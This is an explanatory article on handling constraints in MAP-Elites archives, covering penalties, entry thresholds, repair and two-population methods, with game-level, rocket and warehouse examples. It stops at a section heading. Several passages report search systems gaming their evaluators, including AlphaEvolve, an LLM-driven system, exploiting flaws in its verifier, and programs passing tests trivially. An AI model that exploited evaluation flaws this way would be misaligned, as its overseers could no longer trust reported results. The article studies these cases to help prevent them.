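# Constraint handling in MAP-Elites: feasible and infeasible archives, penalties and the exploits they leave

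## What does MAP-Elites keep, and which of its solutions are unwanted?

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is an evolutionary algorithm that returns a collection of solutions to a design problem instead of a single best one. The user chooses a few features in which the solutions should differ, such as the height and weight of a robot. The algorithm divides the space of those features into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed description of the algorithm. Researchers class it as a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for solutions that are both good and different from one another.

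Such a collection often contains unwanted solutions, such as a game level that can't be completed, a part that can't be manufactured, or a design that scores well only because of a bug in the simulator. Constraint handling is meant to keep these out by setting conditions that a solution must meet regardless of its score.

### The loop

Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, used MAP-Elites to search for short scenes of the platform game Super Mario Bros. Each solution x was a list of 32 numbers, which a neural network they had trained on 15 existing levels turned into a scene of 16 by 56 tiles. The score f(x) was the share of the scene that an automated player crossed from left to right, so a score of 1 meant completion.

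The descriptor b(x) is the set of measured features that determines which cell a solution belongs to. Here it consisted of the number of enemies (0 to 25) and the number of sky tiles (0 to 150), the team's name for objects above a certain height. One cell for each pair of values gives a grid of 26 × 151, or 3,926 cells. The archive is this grid together with the solutions stored in it, and an elite is the solution currently stored in a cell.

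The archive starts empty. The algorithm generates a batch of random solutions (100 in the Mario runs), evaluates each one and puts it in its cell, keeping the better one where two collide. From then on it repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks a filled cell at random, and the elite in that cell becomes the parent.
2. It makes an altered copy of the parent by mutation, which means small random changes to the numbers, or by crossover, which mixes in parts of another elite.
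3. It evaluates the copy. In the Mario case the network builds the scene and the automated player runs through it, which yields the score.
4. It computes the descriptor, here by counting enemies and sky tiles, and so finds the cell.
5. It applies the replacement rule: the newcomer enters if the cell is empty or if the newcomer scores higher than the elite already there. Otherwise the algorithm discards the newcomer.

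Suppose a new scene has 6 enemies and 40 sky tiles, and the player crosses 70% of it, for a score of 0.7. If no earlier scene had those counts, the algorithm stores the new one. If the cell already holds a scene with a score of 0.5, the new scene replaces it. If the elite there has a score of 0.9, the algorithm discards the new scene, even though 0.7 might be higher than the scores of the elites in a hundred other cells. The Mario runs stopped after 10,000 evaluations.

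Competition is therefore strictly local. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, express this by treating an archive of M cells as M separate problems, one for each cell $c_m$:

$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(x) \in c_m .$$

Each cell poses a separate problem, but MAP-Elites searches for their solutions together, because a parent from one cell can have offspring in another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in a test with small neural networks. Most elites had parents from the same region of the grid, but whole lineages crossed many regions.

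Coverage is the share of an archive's cells that hold a solution. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) uses the term in this sense, alongside the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores of all elites. Mouret and Clune instead divided by the number of cells that can be filled at all, a difference that matters when there are constraints. They noted that a cell can stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search has missed it. A constraint adds a third possible reason, which is that solutions exist but all of them break the constraint. Lower coverage after the designer adds a constraint therefore doesn't show that the search got worse.

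### What was in the Mario archive

Plain MAP-Elites filled an average of 19.4% of the Mario grid over 20 runs, which is roughly 760 elites. The automated player could finish 78.1% of these scenes and failed to finish the other 165 or so. The QD-score of 692.5 implies that it got, on average, a little under 60% of the way through the scenes it failed.

The replacement rule explains why the MAP-Elites archive contained broken scenes. A scene with a gap too wide to jump scores badly, but it can still fill an empty cell, where it stays until a better scene with the same counts replaces it. Fontaine and colleagues also ran CMA-ES, a conventional optimiser, which optimised for playability alone. A larger share of the cells it reached held completable scenes (93.0%), but it reached only 8.0% of the grid. Some of the broken scenes in the MAP-Elites archive are there because MAP-Elites searched more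 of the grid.

Unwanted solutions also produce offspring, because MAP-Elites chooses parents uniformly from the filled cells, regardless of score. So by the end of a Mario run, more than one parent in five was a scene the player could not finish.

### The constrained problem

The score in the Mario experiment did two jobs at once: it ranked the scenes, and it was the only thing that separated playable from unplayable ones. A designer who would rather rank levels by something else, say the variety of jumps they call for, has to state playability separately, as a constraint. The general form, which Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, give for minimisation, reads as follows when the aim is a high score:

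$$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0 \;\; (i = 1,\dots,m), \qquad h_j(x) = 0 \;\; (j = 1,\dots,p).$$

Each $g_i$ must be at most zero, and each $h_j$ must equal zero. If s(x) is the share of a level that the automated player crosses, then the requirement that the player can complete the level becomes g(x) = 1 − s(x) ≤ 0. The requirement that a level has exactly one exit becomes h(x) = (number of exits) − 1 = 0. A solution is feasible if it meets every stated constraint and infeasible otherwise.

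The violation measures how far a solution is from meeting the constraints. A common way to compute it is to add up the excesses:

$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\, g_i(x)\bigr) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \max\bigl(0,\, |h_j(x)| - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

The tolerance ε is needed because a search over real numbers will hardly ever hit exactly zero. The benchmark that Fioravanzo and Iacca used sets ε to 0.0001. Apart from this tolerance, v(x) is zero for feasible solutions and positive for all others. A level that the player gets 60% of the way through has a violation of 0.4.

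Summing the violations is a convention, and it involves choices such as how to scale constraints measured in different units. Fioravanzo and Iacca avoided scaling by keeping one number per constraint. Many practical checks return only yes or no, so the violation is either 0 or 1, and a level that is one tile short of playable gets the same value as a level made of solid rock.

In MAP-Elites, a solution to each cell's problem must satisfy the constraints as well as the cell condition b(x) ∈ $c_m$. The algorithm never has to enforce the cell condition, since a solution that misses one cell lands in another. An infeasible solution also lands in a cell, but the basic algorithm has no rule for handling it. The designer has to decide whether to discard the solution, lower its score, or store it apart from the feasible ones.

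### Broken, trivial, exploit

Solutions can be unwanted in different ways, and constraints do not deal equally well with all of them.

A broken solution fails a check that somebody can write down, as the Mario scene with the uncrossable gap does. The share of solutions that are broken depends heavily on how the search generates candidates. The network in the Mario experiment had learned from human-made levels, and even random sampling from it gave completable scenes in 75.3% of the cells it filled. Searches without that kind of training can do much worse. In the tests of *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025), a set of content-generation problems from games, evolutionary algorithms consistently ended with no feasible individual in the final population on Super Mario Bros and Lode Runner.

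Trivial solutions meet the objective without doing the intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one account, GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, had to fix a buggy sorting program. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

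The Mario experiment produced milder cases of this. In one playable scene from a variant of MAP-Elites, the player runs in a straight line to the exit. Whether that is unwanted depends on the descriptor. Fontaine and colleagues found this scene with a descriptor of eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the player jumps or stomps on an enemy. The scene was in the cell where all eight are "no", and it is arguably the right answer for that cell. The result was more questionable with the descriptor based on enemies and sky tiles, where a scene crowded with raised tiles counted as elaborate even though the player finished it without reaching most of them.

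An exploit is a solution that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluation, in a way that the designer did not intend and would reject on sight. Lehman and colleagues also describe how Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once. They created forces so large that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and came out as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so the controllers received a perfect score.

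The braking controllers had a false score, and a correct calculation of the same quantity would have put them near the bottom. The empty list's score, however, was correct. Nothing in the list was out of order, so a more careful program would have returned the same verdict; the problem was that the tests checked too little. Many cases, though not all, can be sorted by asking whether an accurate evaluation would still give the high score.

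*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds in work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions. It also found ways to exploit flaws in the verifier, for instance where the verifier replaced a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, with a discrete approximation. A function checked only at chosen points can pass and still be negative between them. In that example the constraint itself is flawed, because the g(x) that the computer evaluates only approximates the one the mathematician intended. The case is relevant to archives because MAP-Elites partly inspired AlphaEvolve's store of programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart,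 sorts programs into cells and applies the same replacement rule.

Under that rule, some unwanted solutions are much harder to replace than others. A broken level usually has a low score, at least when the score reflects what is broken, so the first decent level that lands in its cell replaces it. A trivial level with the top score of 1 is harder to remove, because a newcomer must score strictly higher and an interesting level that also scores 1 is rejected. An exploit with an inflated score may be impossible to replace, because no legitimate solution can score as high. If offspring tend to land near their parents, as they did in Mouret and Clune's test, an exploit is also likely to spread to nearby cells.

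### Infeasible and unwanted are different sets

A solution is infeasible if it violates a stated constraint, and unwanted if the designer would reject it after looking at it. The two sets overlap, often a great deal, but neither contains the other.

Lehman and colleagues describe a lens system that shows how an unwanted solution can be feasible. An evolutionary algorithm found a design that outperformed the best earlier ones by a factor of two and met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The specifications set no limit on thickness, so the design counted as feasible, and it was the best in the comparison. A limit would have made it an ordinary broken solution, one that violates a constraint. A loophole is a gap like this in the stated objective and constraints, which lets an exploit count as feasible.

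Lehman and colleagues have a better explanation for this than carelessness: experts know much that they never put into the scoring function, and some solutions seem so ridiculous to them that they don't think to exclude them. For example, an optical engineer would not think to specify that a lens should be thinner than a house.

A designer may also want a solution that the constraints forbid. Fontaine and colleagues call their automated player's progress an approximation of playability. A person might be able to finish a scene that the automated player cannot, but a strict constraint would reject it. Fioravanzo and Iacca point to applications in which some constraints are soft, so that a small violation is acceptable in exchange for a better objective value. Unforeseen solutions can be welcome too. Lehman and colleagues devote a category of their collection to welcome results that surpassed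 what the experimenters had thought possible.

Constraint handling acts on the infeasible set. Its effect on unwanted solutions depends on how closely the designer has made the two sets match, which the designer often learns only by inspecting results. Inspecting a single winning design is quick, but inspecting an archive of 760 elites takes much longer, and a program search may produce far more candidates than that. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that leaves this inspection to a second AI agent, which rejects candidate programs that exploit the evaluation function before the rest enter the database. The search can then exclude unwanted programs without anyone having to define "unwanted" as an inequality, though its success depends on how well the reviewer recognises exploits.

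## What happens when infeasible solutions are rejected, penalised or repaired?

The simplest way to deal with an infeasible solution is the death penalty, in which the algorithm discards the solution or gives it a score of zero. *Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius) reports that early researchers in constrained optimisation gave infeasible solutions a score of zero, which eliminated them under most selection methods. That holds for a conventional genetic algorithm, where all solutions compete for places in a single population, but in a MAP-Elites archive a solution with a score of zero may keep its place for the whole run.

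### Discarding and scoring zero

If the algorithm discards infeasible solutions, every elite and every parent meets the stated constraints. Coverage then counts only cells where the search found a feasible solution.

Liapis and colleagues point out that if the initial population contains no feasible solution, the death penalty amounts to random search until one is found. If one random solution in 1,000 is feasible, an initial batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, the archive is empty and MAP-Elites has no parents to mutate, so it must keep drawing random solutions, 1,000 more on average, until it finds a feasible one.

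Later in the run, rejecting every infeasible solution (the death penalty) wastes offspring. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, note that a single mutation often makes a very good solution infeasible. If a level lacks only one ladder, the algorithm discards everything that was right about it. Liapis and colleagues warn that minimal criteria novelty search, a search for novelty that uses the death penalty, can get stuck on a small island of feasible solutions, because a mutation would have to cross the infeasible gap in one step. They accept that the death penalty may do little harm where infeasible solutions are rare.

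Giving infeasible solutions a score of zero works differently, because it doesn't keep them out of empty cells, which accept any solution. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026), which includes MAP-Elites among its search methods, presents accepting any solution into an empty cell as a strength, because it encourages exploration.

Schrum and Crosby (2025) used this kind of scoring in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets*. They evolved rocket designs in a flight simulator, then built and launched some of them. A design's score was 40 minus the standard deviation of its peak altitude over three simulated flights in different winds, so consistent rockets scored best. They measured stability as the distance between the centre of pressure and the centre of gravity, in body diameters. A rocket with stability below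 1 scored 0 because it was likely to flip over and endanger spectators. The archive was a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with altitude on one axis and a combination of nose type and stability on the other.

Under plain MAP-Elites, an unstable rocket enters any empty cell it lands in. Another unstable rocket can't replace it, because both score 0, but the first stable one to land there will. Until then, the unstable rocket can become a parent like any other elite. Fitness also doesn't guide the search towards stability, because a rocket that narrowly misses the limit scores the same as one that misses it by a wide margin.

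Schrum and Crosby clipped stability to the range from 1 to 3 before computing the cell. Unstable rockets are therefore confined to six of the 100 columns, one for each nose type, which they share with barely stable rockets. An unstable rocket's position in the grid suggests a stability of 1 when the true figure may be far lower, and only its score of 0 shows that it is unstable.

### Penalties and empty cells

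A penalty lets the algorithm keep infeasible solutions but lowers their scores. It replaces the score f(x) with

$$W(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, v(x),$$

where v(x) is the violation and the weight λ is the price of one unit of it. Feasible solutions keep their full score. Kimbrough and colleagues describe penalties as the most commonly used approach, and one that needs no knowledge of the particular problem. Some designers take off a constant amount instead, or adjust the penalty as the search goes on.

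In MAP-Elites, a penalty affects which solutions stay in the archive only when two solutions compete for the same cell. Suppose a feasible solution that scores 5 competes with an infeasible one that scores 9 with a violation of 2. With a penalty weight of λ, the infeasible solution's penalised score is 9 − 2λ, so the feasible one scores higher only if λ exceeds 2. If λ is exactly 2, they tie, and the archive keeps whichever was found first.

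In cell B, the search has found only an infeasible candidate, which scores 8 with a violation of 4. At λ = 3, its penalised score is 8 − 12 = −4, but it enters because the cell is empty. Raising λ would not prevent this. At λ = 100, the candidate would score −392 and still enter.

Unless the designer also sets a minimum score for entry, a penalty keeps an infeasible solution out of a cell only if the search has found a feasible one for that cell. Feasible solutions are most likely to be missing from cells whose features make the constraint hard to satisfy. For example, if the descriptor includes the width of the widest gap in a level and the constraint requires that the player can cross it, the cells for very wide gaps will fill with levels that nobody can finish.

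The solution in cell B is as likely to become a parent as the elite in cell A, which can be useful. If one of its offspring lands in cell B with the same raw score and a violation of 3, the offspring's penalised score of −1 beats the parent's −4, and the cell now holds a solution closer to feasibility. A flat score of zero for infeasible solutions wouldn't favour the offspring over its parent.

Very high penalties are much the same as the death penalty, and very low ones fill the population with infeasible solutions that score well on the objective. Something in between seems right, but Kimbrough and colleagues object that there is no known way to work out from basic principles how large the penalty should be.

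A second and arguably more fundamental problem is that a penalised score combines how good a solution is with how far it is from being feasible. With a penalty weight of λ = 3, an infeasible solution with a raw score of 9 and a violation of 2 gets a penalised score of 3, while one with a raw score of 4 and a violation of 0.5 gets 2.5. The algorithm ranks the first higher, although the second is much closer to feasible.

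The case for penalties is mostly practical: a penalty changes one line of the evaluation, leaves the rest of the algorithm alone and needs no second archive. The objection about penalty size is also weaker for MAP-Elites than for the genetic algorithms that Kimbrough and colleagues were discussing. In an archive without a minimum score, even a very large λ removes infeasible solutions only from cells that have a feasible one. In other cells, the least bad infeasible solution stays and can have offspring. As λ grows, the ranking within each cell approaches an order in which feasible solutions beat infeasible ones and smaller violations beat larger ones. A designer who accepts that order can choose a large λ. However, the finished archive still contains infeasible solutions, which somebody has to find and remove.

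### A minimum score for entry

An entry threshold is a score that a candidate must exceed even if its cell is empty. With a threshold of 0 and λ = 3, the candidate for cell B is no longer admitted, because its score of −4 is below 0, and the cell stays empty. The table shows how the outcome depends on λ, assuming that both candidates for cell A are generated at some point.

| λ | Cell A: penalised score of the infeasible solution | Cell A ends up with | Cell B: penalised score | Cell B, no threshold | Cell B, threshold 0 |
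|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | the infeasible solution | 4 | enters | enters |
| 3 | 3 | the feasible solution | −4 | enters | stays out |
| 100 | −191 | the feasible solution | −392 | enters | stays out |

The threshold keeps infeasible solutions out only if the penalty is large enough. An infeasible solution stays out of an empty cell if f(x) − λv(x) is no higher than the threshold τ, so λ must be at least (f(x) − τ)/v(x). For the candidate in cell B, with τ = 0, λ must be at least 2. If that candidate's violation were only 0.01, λ would have to be at least 800. Where violations can be arbitrarily small and raw scores exceed the threshold, no λ excludes every infeasible solution. Yes-or-no constraints are easier to handle because every violation is at least 1. If raw scores never exceed 10, a λ of 10 and a threshold of 0 keep all infeasible solutions out.

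Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, built entry thresholds into a quality-diversity algorithm, though for another purpose. They started from CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites that samples new solutions around a search point and moves that point towards wherever the archive is improving most. CMA-ME tends to leave promising regions too early. Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at a minimum acceptable quality that the user chooses. When a solution with score f exceeds t, it takes the cell, and the threshold moves part of the way towards its score:

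$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f .$$

With a small α, the threshold rises slowly, so the search can keep gaining from the same region. CMA-ME corresponds to the case where α is 1 and the starting threshold is an arbitrarily large negative number, so any solution can enter an empty cell.

A starting threshold of 0 would reject every unstable rocket, since a score of 0 does not exceed 0. But when penalties are in use, the threshold can rise so slowly that an infeasible solution replaces a feasible one with a higher score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis set α to 0.01 in their experiments. With that setting, if the feasible solution in cell A enters with its score of 5, the threshold rises from 0 to only 0.05. The infeasible solution, with a penalised score of 3 at λ = 3, then exceeds the threshold and replaces the feasible one. Partly for this reason, users of CMA-MAE keep a second record of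 the best solution per cell. That record normally has no threshold, so a designer who relies on a threshold to exclude infeasible solutions has to apply it there as well.

A threshold also excludes feasible solutions with low scores. *Motif Diversity in Human Liver ChIP-seq Data Using MAP-Elites* (2026) searches for short DNA patterns, and a negative score means that a pattern is weak, not that it is invalid. A threshold of 0 would therefore reject patterns that break no constraint.

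Designers can avoid this by scoring every feasible solution above every infeasible one. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (Bhaumik, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2025) does so for levels of Lode Runner, a game in which the player has to collect all the gold. While some of the gold is out of reach, a level's score depends only on playability and stays below 1. Once the player can reach all of it, the score is 1 plus a measure of how closely the level resembles the original. This method needs no λ and judges playability separately from resemblance, which a penalty would combine.

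With this score, a threshold of 1 would separate feasible from infeasible levels almost perfectly, but enforcing it during the run would have made the search much harder to start, because the search began from broken levels and needed them as parents. It is safer to admit infeasible solutions during the run and delete them at the end. If feasible solutions always replace infeasible ones, the deletion empties only cells where the search never found a feasible solution. With a weak penalty, it can also empty cells where the search did find one. At λ = 1, cell A ends the run with the infeasible solution, and deleting it leaves the cell empty even though the search had found a feasible solution that scored 5.

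### Penalised tabletop layouts

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties in an archive. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software predicts which object the person wants and helps them reach it. The prediction is easier if the objects on the table are well placed, so the team used CMA-ME to search for good layouts. A layout's score measures how clearly the intended object stands out from the alternatives in the worst case, after an allowance for joystick noise. A positive score means that, under the model's approximations, the software identifies the right object at least 95% of the time.

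The archive was a grid of 20 by 20 cells. One axis was the average distance between objects, and the other was how far their centre lay from the centre of the workspace. There were three constraints:

- All objects had to lie within a workspace of 0.55 by 0.90 metres.
- Any two objects had to be at least 0.12 metres apart.
- Every object had to be at least 0.15 metres from the starting position of the robot's gripper.

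The team subtracted penalties for constraint violations from each layout's score. In the main text they write that the constraints ensure that archived layouts are physically realisable. In the appendix they write only that penalties discourage infeasible layouts from entering, and they give neither the size of the penalties nor a minimum score for entry. The appendix's weaker claim is correct under the ordinary rules of CMA-ME, because an infeasible layout could enter any empty cell and stay there until a layout with a higher score replaced it.

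CMA-ME makes this worse in one respect. Fontaine and Nikolaidis explain that it ranks every solution that opens a new cell above every solution that improves an occupied one, and moves its search point towards the higher-ranked solutions. An infeasible layout in an empty cell therefore influences the search more than a feasible layout that improves an occupied cell.

The archives were almost full, with coverage between 93.5% and 100% in the six scenes, but it is unclear how many of the elites were infeasible. There may be very few, because most cells probably have some feasible layout, and a sufficiently large penalty would let it outscore any infeasible one. The simulation results are less likely to be affected than the archive as a whole, because they use only the best-scoring layout for each scene, and the team checked separately that the robot could grasp the objects in it. The risk is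 greater for a practitioner who follows the team's suggestion and picks from the hundreds of other layouts. Recomputing the three constraints for each elite would show how many are infeasible with little effort.

An entry threshold of 0 would have been a poor fix because it would have emptied the archive for the hardest scene, which had eight objects to choose from. The best layout there scored −0.99, but it raised accuracy to 54%, from 25% for random layouts, according to the team's results table. In the easiest scene, the best score was 8.03. A penalty or threshold that suits one scene can be wrong for another, which is the problem of scale that Kimbrough and colleagues described.

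### Repair by integer programming

Repair changes an infeasible solution until it meets the constraints. Usually the aim is to change as little as possible, so that the repaired version R(x) is the feasible solution closest to x:

$$R(x) = \arg\min_{y \,:\, v(y)=0} d(x, y).$$

Here d counts the changes, such as tiles that differ. The algorithm then uses the score f(R(x)) and the descriptor b(R(x)). If the repair always succeeds, no infeasible solution enters the archive, and the empty-cell problem disappears without a λ or threshold. However, the repair procedure is hard to write. Liapis and colleagues say that this takes considerable domain knowledge and is often as hard as the original problem.

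A general-purpose solver can do much of the repair of tile-based game levels. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 50 human-made levels of a simplified version of The Legend of Zelda, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door. The network's levels looked right, but only 24.3% were playable. The team therefore wrote the rules of a playable level as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole-number variables. The rules require that each tile holds exactly one object, that the level has one player, one key and one door, that walls surround it, and that enemies cover less than 60% of the available space.

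The requirement that the player can reach the key and the door is harder to express, so the team modelled it as the flow of an imaginary fluid. The player's tile supplies the fluid, the key and the door each absorb one unit, and walls block the flow. The equations have a solution only if open paths connect the player to both. Among all levels that satisfy the rules, the solver picks the one closest to the broken level, counting 1 for each tile an object moves and 10 for each object deleted.

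All 1,000 repaired levels were playable, and a repair took 0.13 seconds on average. Some broken levels became identical once repaired, such as two that each lacked a different piece of the outer wall until the solver filled the gaps. In an archive, this wastes some variation, because two different offspring can end up as one solution. The repaired levels also fell short of the human ones in key placement, which no constraint covered. Human designers tend to put the key far from the door, with an average shortest path of 12.5 steps, compared with 8.6 in the repaired levels and 7.8 when the solver started from random tiles.

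Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, used this kind of repair in a quality-diversity search. They wanted kitchens for the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot would share the work in different ways. CMA-ME generated a list of numbers, a neural network turned the list into a kitchen, and the solver repaired the kitchen. Two simulated agents then cooked in it, and their performance determined the score and the descriptor, such as how many more onions the robot carried than the human. Without repair, many kitchens would have had no meaningful descriptor, because the agents can't divide the work of cooking soup if, for example, there is no pot.

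The archive stored the unrepaired list of numbers, so the search ran over unrepaired designs, while the score and the cell described the kitchen after repair. This works as long as anyone who uses the archive runs the same repair.

*Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) used MAP-Elites to change the tiles of a warehouse floor directly. Each solution was a floor layout with shelves, and its score was the number of deliveries that a fleet of simulated robots completed per time step. The algorithm mutated an elite, repaired the result and then measured both score and descriptor on the repaired layout. The number of shelves had to stay fixed, and the repair step enforced this so that mutation could change tiles freely.

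One of the descriptor's features in that study was the number of connected groups of shelves, which repair can change. Suppose that a layout has five groups and a mutation removes a shelf that joined two halves of one group. The layout now has six groups and is one shelf short. If the solver puts the missing shelf back, it recreates the original layout, which is no better than the copy already in its cell. If the solver instead adds a shelf to the edge of another group, the layout keeps its six groups and may open a new cell. Both repairs change one tile, so if both meet the other constraints, the objective doesn't favour either, yet the solver's choice determines whether the mutation has any effect.

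Repair can also be slow. In the warehouse study, repairing a layout took up to two minutes, and simulating the robots took up to ten. The team therefore trained a neural network to predict the outcome of both steps and used the real solver and simulator only on selected layouts.

A search can also come to depend on the solver. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata*, evolved small neural networks that generate warehouses, with repair as before. The solver picks arbitrarily among equally small repairs, and they worried that it, rather than the networks, would create the patterns. So they added a bonus for similarity between the layout before and after repair. The bonus is equivalent to a penalty on the size of the repair, and its weight is another λ to choose.

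The results for this bonus are mixed. The team trained generators on small warehouses and then used them to produce large ones of 101 by 102 tiles. When all workstations were equally busy, the large warehouse generated with a weight of 5 avoided congestion in 90% of simulations, compared with 0% for weights of 0 and 1. The solver repaired the layout with a weight of 5 in 20 seconds. When some workstations were busier than others, the success rates were 84% for a weight of 5, 62% for a weight of 0 and 8% for a weight of 1. Here, the layout with a weight of 5 took over four hours to repair and was less similar to its unrepaired version than the one with a weight of 1, so something other than similarity must account for part of the difference. Each figure also comes from a single chosen generator, so luck could have had a large effect.

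Some repair methods don't search for the smallest change. In the rocket study, some fin shapes would have crashed the simulator, so Schrum and Crosby replaced them with a default fin. This is quick and always works, but every design with a faulty fin gets the same replacement, and mutations to the fin have no effect until they produce a valid shape.

### Repair by search

An evolutionary search can also repair infeasible solutions. Bhaumik and colleagues started from 20 broken Lode Runner levels, each 32 by 22 tiles, in which the player could reach only part of the gold. Mutation changed up to ten tiles at a time, sometimes by copying a tile back from the original level. They ran MAP-Elites with the numbers of added ropes and added ladders as the descriptor, so that the archive would offer several repairs for the same level.

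Deleting unreachable gold was an easy way to cheat, because it made a level completable with a smaller change than building a route to the gold. The team therefore barred mutation from adding or removing gold. The Zelda repair had a similar safeguard, since the program required exactly one key and penalised deletions heavily. When Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler measure that only counted changed tiles, the solver repaired a level by replacing an enemy with a wall.

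MAP-Elites repaired all 20 levels, as did an evolution strategy, a conventional evolutionary algorithm that looked for a single best repair. Random search succeeded 26% of the time. For the most badly broken levels, MAP-Elites needed 7.9 changes on average and the evolution strategy 9.2. For the least broken, they needed 4.2 and 4.7. This advantage is small, and MAP-Elites had ten times as many evaluations (2 million against 200,000). Its main benefit was a wider choice of repairs. It filled 68% of the archive's cells, while the playable levels that the evolution strategy found along the way would have filled 25%.

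Part of that coverage came from levels that needed no extra ladders or ropes, where the algorithm sometimes added useless ones at random places and so reached another cell. These levels were playable and counted as separate repairs, although the player did not use the additions to reach the gold. Bhaumik and colleagues suggest counting only the ladders and ropes that the player uses, which would change the descriptor but not the constraint.

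## Why keep a separate population of infeasible solutions?

Repair usually requires a solver or a problem-specific procedure, but selection can repair some solutions without either. If infeasible solutions compete only with one another, and those closest to feasibility have the most offspring, some of their descendants may eventually meet the constraints. Kimbrough and colleagues used this idea in their feasible-infeasible two-population genetic algorithm (FI-2Pop), which they describe as a generic repair mechanism. Constrained MAP-Elites, described in *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019), later put the same two populations in every cell of an archive.

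### How FI-2Pop works

One population holds only feasible solutions and the other only infeasible ones. A solution's fitness, which decides how likely it is to become a parent, depends on which population it is in:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } v(x) = 0, \\ M - v(x) & \text{if } v(x) > 0. \end{cases}$$

Here f is the objective, v is the summed violation, and M is a constant large enough to keep the fitness of infeasible solutions positive. The algorithm never compares a feasible solution's fitness with an infeasible one's, so there is no penalty weight to choose.

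Kimbrough and colleagues kept 50 solutions in each population. At the start, the algorithm draws random solutions until it has 50 feasible ones or has made 5,000 attempts, and it fills the infeasible population in the same way. Each generation then has five steps:

1. The feasible population produces 50 offspring by crossover and mutation. Solutions with better objective values are more likely to become parents.
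2. The algorithm tests each offspring against the constraints. Feasible offspring stay, and infeasible ones move to the infeasible population.
3. It cuts the infeasible population back to 50, favouring small violations.
4. The infeasible population produces 50 offspring of its own. Solutions with smaller violations are more likely to become parents.
5. The algorithm tests these offspring too. Infeasible ones stay, and feasible ones move to the feasible population, where they compete on the objective until the algorithm has cut that population back to 50.

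A feasible solution never breeds with an infeasible one. Genetic material passes between the populations only when an offspring's feasibility differs from its parents'. The death penalty would discard the level that lacks only one ladder, but FI-2Pop moves it to the infeasible population, where its small violation makes it a likely parent. If a mutation puts the ladder back, the offspring returns to the feasible population with the level's other good features intact.

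The use of two populations predates FI-2Pop. *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) describes an earlier algorithm by Le Riche and colleagues that applied a large penalty in one population and a small one in the other, and let the two interbreed. It was meant to approach the edge of the feasible region from both sides, but it needed two penalty weights, whereas FI-2Pop needs none. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), which searches for formulas that fit data and have a required shape, chose FI-2Pop because it needed no penalty tuning or changes to the original algorithm, and added little computation.

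FI-2Pop can also start with no feasible solutions. The infeasible population then evolves towards feasibility by itself, and Kimbrough and colleagues cite an earlier application in which the first feasible solutions appeared only after more than 2,500 generations.

### The boundary argument

One reason to keep infeasible solutions is to save good material that would otherwise be discarded. Another, given by Kimbrough and colleagues, is that in many problems the best feasible solutions lie on the boundary of the feasible region, because the objective and the constraints conflict. For example, the lightest shelf that can carry a required load is one that can only just carry it.

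Selection for small violations drives the infeasible population towards the boundary of the feasible region. Children tend to resemble their parents, so the feasible children of these solutions usually land just inside the boundary. They are also likely to differ from the feasible solutions already there, because their parents weren't selected for the objective. Some will be poor and soon disappear, but they add variety for selection to act on.

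The argument is weaker if the best solution lies well inside the feasible region. Kimbrough and colleagues expect the infeasible population to be of little use in that case and to slow the search without otherwise harming it. They also warn that if the best solutions are in the interior and nearly equally good ones lie near the boundary, the algorithm may settle on those near the boundary. They suggest that the death penalty might do better on such a problem.

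Concentrating the search on the boundary is also risky when the feasibility check is approximate. Such a search returns many solutions that barely pass, and the check is most likely to be wrong about these. For example, a level that the automated player barely finishes is less certain to be playable than one it finishes easily.

Selecting for small violations also doesn't necessarily lead to new feasible regions. Suppose the feasible region consists of several separate islands. An infeasible population can in principle cross the gap between two islands in small steps, which is impossible under the death penalty. But when a solution has just left an island, moving back reduces its violation fastest, so FI-2Pop may keep returning to islands it has already found.

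### One run on the Yuan problem

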